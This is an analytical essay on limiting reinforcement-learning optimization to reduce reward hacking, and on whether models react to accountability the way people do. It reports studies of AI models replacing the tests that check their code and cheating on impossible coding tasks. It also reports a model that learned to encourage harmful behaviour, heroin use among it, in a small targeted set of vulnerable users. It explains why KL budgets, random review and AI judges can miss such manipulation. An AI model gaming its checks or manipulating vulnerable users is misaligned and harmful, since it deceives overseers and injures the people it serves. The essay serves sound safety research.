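The other approach is to drop the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites DAPO, a widely used recipe from 2025, among the papers that describe a KL penalty as needlessly conservative for long reasoning. DAPO also loosened a separate limit on how much a single round of updates can raise a token's probability. When Khatri and colleagues varied that limit, the model's performance ceiling rose as they loosened it, then fell when they loosened it too far. Some limits on optimization can therefore improve the final result if developers set them well.

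These recipes differ in too many ways to show how much the penalty alone reduces capability. Direct comparisons are more useful, but their results vary. In the mathematics experiments with an exact answer check, a KL penalty lowered one small model's score by about 8 points and a larger model's by less than 1. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes testing a small penalty in TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that use a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so Lambert and the other developers left it out.

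### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at giving answers it could already find, a developer can limit training and recover some of the lost capability by sampling more answers, but sampling can't replace training that creates new abilities.

Dymetman summarizes the evidence for the first view. After this kind of training, models get more problems right on a single attempt, but the share of problems they solve at least once in many attempts often falls, sometimes below that of the original model. Training seems to concentrate probability on some of the solutions the model already had. For the opposing view, Khatri and colleagues write that ProRL's longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

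R1-Zero's starting score shows how much depends on this. Suppose the original model had a 15.6% chance of solving every AIME problem. With nine independent attempts, it would solve each problem at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.156)⁹ = 78%

A perfect checker could then pick out the correct answers and match R1-Zero's final score without any reinforcement learning. But the same average could come from a model that solves a fifth of the problems 78% of the time and never solves the rest, so unlimited sampling would raise its score only to 20%. The real model was presumably somewhere between these two cases.

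Where sampling works, it creates much less opportunity for gaming than training does. If a coding model starts out gaming its tests 0.09% of the time, picking the best of nine answers can raise the rate to at most 0.8%. Training raised the LeetCode models from the same starting rate to 79%.

The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts can already solve it in some sense, but it would need about 690,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success. Sampling that many times is not a practical substitute for training, whether or not the ability counts as new.

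Sampling several answers also requires a way to choose one. Majority voting does this without a checker. In *DeepSeek-R1*, voting over 64 answers per problem raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 71.0% to 86.7%. (The 71.0% comes from an earlier version of the paper, which reported a lower single-answer score than the later version.) But voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is much less likely for a model that starts at 15.6%.

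Unlimited training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Dymetman explains why this happens when every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers, so the reward alone doesn't preserve variety. A KL penalty favours the more varied model. In theory this is true however light the penalty is, but real models can't reproduce the ideal solution exactly. Dymetman argues that a very light penalty therefore pushes training towards a few answers that are almost always right. A heavier penalty may lower a model's score on a single attempt but improve its chance of solving a problem over many attempts.

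A developer can also make up for weaker optimization with a larger model. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Scout's earlier training took more compute, but that kind of training doesn't reward the model for passing flawed tests.

Imitation is another option. DeepSeek used its reasoning models to produce about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions filtered for correctness, and trained smaller models to imitate them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME without any reinforcement learning, better than the same starting model did when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The heavy optimization still happens, but in the model that produces the examples. As in the Countdown experiments, developers would also have to filter out any cheats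 among the examples.

### When stopping early costs nothing

The long mathematics runs support Google DeepMind's view, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that weakening all of an agent's optimization sacrifices too much capability, at least for tasks with a reliable reward. The models kept improving for thousands of updates, so a tight cap would have prevented much of that improvement. But with an unreliable reward, the later part of a run can make a model worse.

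In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to write counselling replies and short stories, using reward models that predicted people's preferences. The rewards rose throughout 200 updates, but scores on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37, and scores on a creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

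Stopping at the peak would have lost no capability in these runs, and would have saved compute. Early stopping protects a model from a bad reward, but it can't provide the gains from training on a better one. To improve the reward, Baldo and colleagues had another model read 32 responses every five updates and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to favour. These penalties allowed more useful training, with the counselling score peaking at 3.92 and the writing score at 62.1.

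DeepSeek had a similar problem with its helpfulness reward. In one run, the reward rose while the model's performance on programming problems fell, which supports DeepSeek's decision to cap training on preference rewards at 400 updates. R1's final training stage ended with those 400 updates. Over the whole stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. Other rewards contributed to the AlpacaEval gain, which may also overstate the real improvement because AI judges can be fooled. Still, with the cap in place, the model made a large apparent gain without getting worse at mathematics.

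Long training can also fail for reasons unrelated to gaming. Khatri and colleagues' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many responses ran past the length limit. Their version of DeepSeek's recipe lasted about 6,000 GPU-hours. In cases like these, performance can fall and not recover without intervention, so a developer who stops training before the fall loses no capability.

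The DeepMind objection is therefore strongest against using the same limit everywhere. DeepSeek put its tightest limit on preference rewards, where gaming was most likely and further training helped least.

### What developers do in 2026

Developers who publish their methods have been moving away from KL penalties for reasoning models and agents. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. These developers still limit each update by ignoring some of the training signal when the current model has drifted too far from the version that wrote the responses. This helps keep training stable but doesn't limit how far the model moves in total over thousands of updates, so it could still learn to game its reward in many small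 steps.

Lambert's main justification is that automatic checks are much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models. This seems right for competition mathematics, where a wrong number fails the check however well the model presents it. It is less reassuring for coding agents, because the LeetCode tests were also automatic checks and the model learned to replace them.

Developers once had a way to hold a model to a KL budget directly. According to Lambert, the first project to apply this kind of training to language models set a target divergence and automatically adjusted the penalty weight by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the model moved too far from the reference. Later developers mostly switched to a small fixed weight or no penalty, and one popular training library deleted its controller for adjusting the weight. Developers could bring the method back fairly easily, but a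 tight target would still reduce performance.

The methods that developers of open-weight models publish are weak evidence of what other leading laboratories do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes better reward models, training for honesty and efforts to reduce exploitation of flawed graders. It doesn't mention KL penalties or step caps.

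In the same post, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI described reward hacking as a growing risk but not as the reason for the pause, so this wasn't early stopping in the sense of ending a run when gaming begins.

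The pause does show that a leading laboratory can interrupt training for safety reasons, though OpenAI says that securing its systems was very costly and caused delays. Monitoring is an alternative to weaker optimization. OpenAI's new system examines models' internal activity, reasoning and actions during training, and uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches. That is substantial, but it doesn't directly restrict how much a model can learn. For a long run with a reliable reward, monitoring could easily be a smaller burden than a tight cap.

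## Whether a lightly optimized model responds to accountability as people do

Suppose one of the four limits works, and a model games its reward in no more than 5% of its responses. Research on human accountability applies to that model only if the 5% is comparable with human rates, the model games its reward in the ways people do, and it reacts to an evaluator roughly as a person would.

### What a 5% gaming rate means

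The Chicago figure of 4–5% is a share of classrooms per year, whereas a model's gaming rate is a share of responses. If a model games each task with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that it games at least one of 20 tasks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

To keep that chance to 5%, the model could game only about 0.26% of its tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, which a widely used model completes very quickly, the rate would have to be about 0.005%.

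The average rate of cheating among people also combines many who never cheat with a few who cheat often, while every copy of a model has the same disposition. The table compares 100 employees, five of whom game every task, with 100 copies of a model that games 5% of its tasks. Each employee or copy does 20 tasks.

| | 100 employees | 100 copies of a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamed tasks, out of 2,000 | 100 | about 100 |
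| Workers with at least one gamed task | 5 | about 64 |
| Gamed tasks a manager finds by checking one task per worker | 5 | about 5 |
| Gamed tasks left after redoing all the work of those caught | 0 | about 90 |

Dismissing the five employees also prevents further cheating, but replacing five copies of the model with five others does not. The model's one advantage is that correcting its training corrects every copy at once.

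Many people lie without lying as much as they could. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on lying, in which usually between 40% and almost 70% of participants were completely honest. It also cites a large meta-analysis that found cheating rates of about 50%, and two experiments in which 2.5% and 3.5% of people lied as much as they could. So the human rate of lying is about 3% if researchers count only the biggest possible lies and about 50% if they count any lie. A model that slightly exaggerates a third of its results might be within the human range, while one that completely falsifies a tenth of them would be outside it.

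A model can also seem human by giving the most common human answer every time. Suppose 60% of people report a die roll honestly and 40% claim a six. Two people picked at random behave the same way 52% of the time, but a model that is always honest matches a random person 60% of the time. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns about measures that reward this kind of matching. It also reports that human answers tend to form several clusters, which suggests distinct types of people, while a model's answers usually form one.

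A model's gaming varies mostly by kind of task, as Claude Opus 5.5's uneven results on CheatBench illustrate. Auditors should therefore check some of a model's work on every kind of task, just as they should check some work from every person when auditing people.

### Manipulating 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Before this, the model had already had safety training and behaved well almost all the time. Each round of training favoured the best-rated sixteenth of conversations over the worst-rated sixteenth. The model learned to tell users what they wanted to hear. When one simulated user, a chef who had survived an overdose, considered taking heroin before a food critic's visit, the model called a small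 dose a great idea.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable to this kind of manipulation and gave the model notes on each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and give everyone else normal advice. When two users sent the same message about losing their temper with staff and family, the model praised the one described as independent for admitting the problem and told the one described as gullible to assert his dominance. In a follow-up experiment where half the users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues made a user's favourite colour the only clue to vulnerability, and the model learned to use that too.

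Con artists also look for gullible people, but it is hard to imagine a counsellor who harms every gullible client and treats all the others well, or who picks victims by their favourite colour. A model that manipulated every vulnerable user and nobody else would fail the test of kind, yet it would easily pass the test of frequency, because its overall gaming rate would be 2%, less than half the Chicago figure.

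Williams and colleagues trained every model until its ratings stopped rising, so their results don't directly show whether light training would have prevented the harmful behaviour. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds, so a step cap would have had to come very early. As a rough guide, a method that only copied the best-rated sixteenth of conversations could make a behaviour up to 16 times as common each round. A behaviour that started at a rate of 0.09%, as in the LeetCode experiments, could reach 1.4% after one round, 23% after two and 100% after three.

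A KL budget might not have helped, because it limits an average over all users. If the model started out manipulating 0.09% of vulnerable users, manipulating all of them would take about 7 nats per conversation. Since vulnerable users are only 2% of all users, the average would be 0.14 nats, just within the 0.15-nat budget that holds overall gaming to 5%. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1.8% would do better, because its cap applies to each prompt separately. From the same starting rate, it could manipulate at most 5% of vulnerable users.

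Early stopping would have needed an unusually careful check. On benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Someone reading conversations at random would have to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing one with a vulnerable user. AI judges recognized blatant encouragement but often missed subtler manipulation. When Williams and colleagues used such judges to filter the training data, the model stopped lying to users about failed bookings and learned to talk them out of booking instead.

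Light training would probably have made the manipulation rarer, but a limit on its average rate could still have left the most vulnerable users unprotected.

### How models react to an evaluator

People who expect to have to justify a decision may think harder because they fear criticism, want the decision to look defensible or feel that the evaluator respects them. A model could change its behaviour in the same way for another reason, such as following an instruction.

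*Truthgate* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet on 60 coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and added one sentence to the prompt. One version said that a person would review the work and the test results, another said that the session was recorded, and a third told the model not to write special code for the tests. All three reduced cheating. The model solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with each sentence and 29 without any, so the sentences did not greatly reduce its ability to do honest work.

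As predicted, the simple rule also led to no more cheating than a notice about monitoring. The rule doesn't mention an evaluator, so the model may have been following instructions rather than reacting to the prospect of a review. The exact rates are also uncertain. When the researchers repeated 20 of the tasks with the original prompt, the model cheated on ten, compared with six the first time.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, ran a study that was closer to an experiment on outcome accountability. A participant reported the colour of a chip, and a model had to estimate how reliable the participant was. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model wasn't given this figure. An estimate of 50% meant ignoring the report entirely.

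In some sessions, nobody scored the model. In others, it knew that a program was scoring its answers with a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − truth)²

Here the truth is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one, and higher scores are better. Always saying 50% scores 0.75, while saying 80% scores 0.84 on average.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, answered about 81% when nobody was scoring it, which is nearly perfect. When it was told about the scoring but never shown the results, it answered 50% in almost every session and didn't change its answer over twelve rounds. Scoring was supposed to raise the model's score but lowered it instead. When the model was shown after each round whether the report had been true, its answers rose from 51% to 76%.

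This resembles an employee who stops committing to anything once someone starts keeping score. Sonnet and a larger OpenAI model also mostly refused to judge the participant when they were scored without feedback, but Haiku refused less often than before, and Opus didn't change. Sonnet and Haiku both come from Anthropic, so developers can't assume that models from the same company will respond alike. Arnold and colleagues are still preparing a human version, so nobody knows yet how people would react to the same rules.

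The experiment had no separate condition for process accountability because every version asked for written reasons. Models gave the same justification for reliabilities anywhere from 50% to 100%, so an evaluator who judged only the stated method would have had trouble telling a good answer from a bad one.

Small changes in wording can also change the result. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) compared models that were individually responsible for flagging problems with models that shared the responsibility. Under the most emphatic of three wordings, individual responsibility made GPT-4.1 Mini better at separating real problems from false alarms by 9.3 percentage points. Under the other two, the improvements were 0.8 and 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In tasks about documentation, individual responsibility made both GPT-4.1 Mini and a Claude model worse under every wording.

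*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered the internal activity of three open-weight models to make them act more or less as if they were being tested, and the effects differed from model to model. Accountability research, by contrast, assumes that most people respond to an evaluator in broadly similar ways.

One effect of accountability on people might carry over to models for a simpler reason. Having to explain a decision makes people think about it for longer, and *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning before answering made open-weight models more honest in moral dilemmas. The researchers caution against reading human intentions into this result. More reasoning does not always help, and in the chip experiment it made some models more likely to ignore the participant's report.

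### How closely models resemble experimental subjects

If reward training makes models less like people, limiting it should preserve some of the resemblance. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's choices. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, did better than versions with further training in almost every comparison.

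The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But they have been growing. For the instruction-following models in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Some of this could be because the models' answers were less random, but Binz and colleagues found that this wasn't the only cause.

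This supports light optimization only indirectly, because the study compared models before and after training but didn't vary the amount of training. Developers also usually apply a KL penalty to a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Staying close to that reference model can't restore any resemblance to people that the earlier training removed.

Studies differ on whether instruction training reduces the resemblance at all. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) argues that it should help, because it teaches models about human preferences and judgments. In that study, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters reproduced the results of seven of nine laboratory experiments on business operations, while one with 7 billion reproduced three. The two studies measured different things, though, and a model can reproduce the average effect of an experiment but still predict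 individual choices badly.

The best-supported finding about accountability is that judging people's methods works better than judging their results on simple tasks but loses that advantage on complex ones. This may be especially hard for models to reproduce because it is an interaction, an effect that depends on another factor. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large project in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of main effects but only 46–63% of interactions. Models often showed larger effects than people did, and sometimes showed effects where the original studies had found none. Several careful attempts to repeat accountability experiments with people have found no effect, so a model that reproduces the original results might be repeating what textbooks say rather than responding as people do.

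Training on human choices can make a model behave more like people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a language model trained on transcripts of psychology experiments, was more human-like on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations. But it isn't a reliable substitute for human participants. When Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning, Centaur's answers diverged noticeably from people's (*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, 2025).

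*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained a driving system for 20 billion steps with a KL penalty that kept it near a model that imitated human drivers. This suggests that even very long training can produce human-like behaviour if the reference model is human-like, so the choice of reference model may matter more than light optimization.

The penalty in that study measured divergence in the opposite direction from usual, so it discouraged a system from dropping human behaviours more than from adding new ones. If a system spent 5% of its time on manoeuvres no person would make, this penalty could be as little as 0.05 nats. The usual penalty would be about 0.84 nats if the reference model made such manoeuvres once in a billion times. Developers who want to prevent strange exploits should therefore use the usual direction. They would also need a good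 record of how accountable people do the job, though Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator trained on it could still do things that no person would.

### Findings that don't require a human-like model

Some results about accountability come from the scoring system rather than from psychology. Honest forecasts mathematically get the best expected Brier score, so any agent that maximizes its expected score will forecast honestly. All-or-nothing targets seem to encourage gaming in managers and also in models, as in Prime Intellect's experiments.

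These results don't depend on light optimization. If anything, a strongly optimized model should follow its incentives more closely than a weakly optimized one. The findings that do require a human-like model, such as the calming effect of having a defensible procedure, have the least evidence in models.

An incentive in a prompt may also have much less effect than one in training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) tested two models on short tasks with outside checks and found that they didn't exaggerate their success, though a simple theory of incentives might predict they would.

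Research on people is also useful because the evaluator is often still a person. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed studying debates between two AI systems before a human judge, with people playing the debaters until AI was good enough. They expected comparisons between methods to carry over to AI better than absolute results. For example, if reviewers catch more cheating when they can question a human worker, the same might be true with an AI worker, even if the share they catch is very different.

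One of their worries was that people are bad at lying. In an informal game, two debaters described a photograph that the judge couldn't see, and one of them lied. The judge could expose the liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. An AI liar might have no trouble with this, in which case the human experiment would make the supervision look safer than it is. A KL penalty or step cap wouldn't solve this, since language models can write fluently before any reward training.

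Human judges are also easy to influence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that judges shifted towards the side whose arguments exploited biases, for example with jargon, fallacies or length. The experiment couldn't establish an effect for any single technique. But the result is about the judges, so it matters however lightly the debaters were optimized.

Economists have studied accountability too, as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who has different interests and whom the principal can't fully monitor. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that this large literature doesn't support fears that AI agents will game their way to power. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, replied that it can't tell us much either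 way:

- Its conclusions often depend on exact assumptions, so a result about one kind of work may not hold for another.
- The agent is rarely more capable than the principal. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was the weaker reasoner.
- Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do.

Light optimization could make the last of these assumptions more realistic. If a limit on optimization keeps a model to exploits that people know about, an evaluator has a better chance of listing what might go wrong. Light optimization does not address the other two problems.

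Hanson answered that people are often unaware of what their agents can do, so anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why. This is reasonable for ordinary workplace gaming but less convincing for a model that picks its victims by their favourite colour. Carlier and Davidson themselves thought that new economic models could help estimate how much AI agents would gain from imperfect monitoring. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that economists already have names and theories for several kinds of AI deception. These theories are useful, but researchers still have to test their predictions on AI models.

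### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study seems to have varied both the kind of accountability and the strength of optimization. An experiment that did so could work like this:

1. Researchers train an open-weight model on tasks with a known loophole, in ten separate runs. They save a copy before training and further copies at KL divergences of 0.15, 1 and 5 nats.
2. They tell each copy that an evaluator will judge its method, or that an evaluator will judge its result, or nothing at all. They use several wordings of each message. Another group gets a rule against cheating that doesn't mention an evaluator, which helps separate accountability from following instructions.
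3. Half of the tasks are simple, with clues that add up, and half are complex, with clues that affect one another. The tasks are new, so the model can't have read about the results.
4. Human participants do the same tasks under the same conditions and have the same chance to cheat. Each person does many tasks, so researchers can tell frequent cheats from occasional ones.
5. The researchers measure accuracy, the gaming rate and how closely each model's choices match people's. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses a KL measure for this that doesn't reward a model merely for being less random.

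The main result would be how much gaming changes when evaluators judge methods instead of results. Researchers would calculate this change for people and for the model at each stage of training.

| How the model's difference compares with people's | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Similar at first, then less so as training continues | Light optimization preserves a human-like response |
| Similar at every stage | The response survives strong optimization, so it doesn't depend on the limits |
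| Unlike people's from the start | Limiting reward training isn't enough |

The model should receive the accountability messages after training, because people arrive at an experiment with their habits already formed. Rewarding a model during training for its methods or its results would instead test which kind of reward produces less gaming.

The statistical analysis should count each training run as roughly one participant, because all the responses from a run come from a single disposition. Even a million responses from one run would provide very little evidence about the next. At the rate *SimHack* reported for Qwen3-4B, ten runs would take about 490 GPU-hours, and each run would supply a full set of saved copies.

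The human side would probably be harder. Suppose that 10% of people game a task when an evaluator judges their results and 5% when an evaluator judges their methods. The experiment would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 1,700 in total for both kinds of accountability and both kinds of task. Testing whether the difference was five points larger on one kind of task than on the other would require about twice as many.
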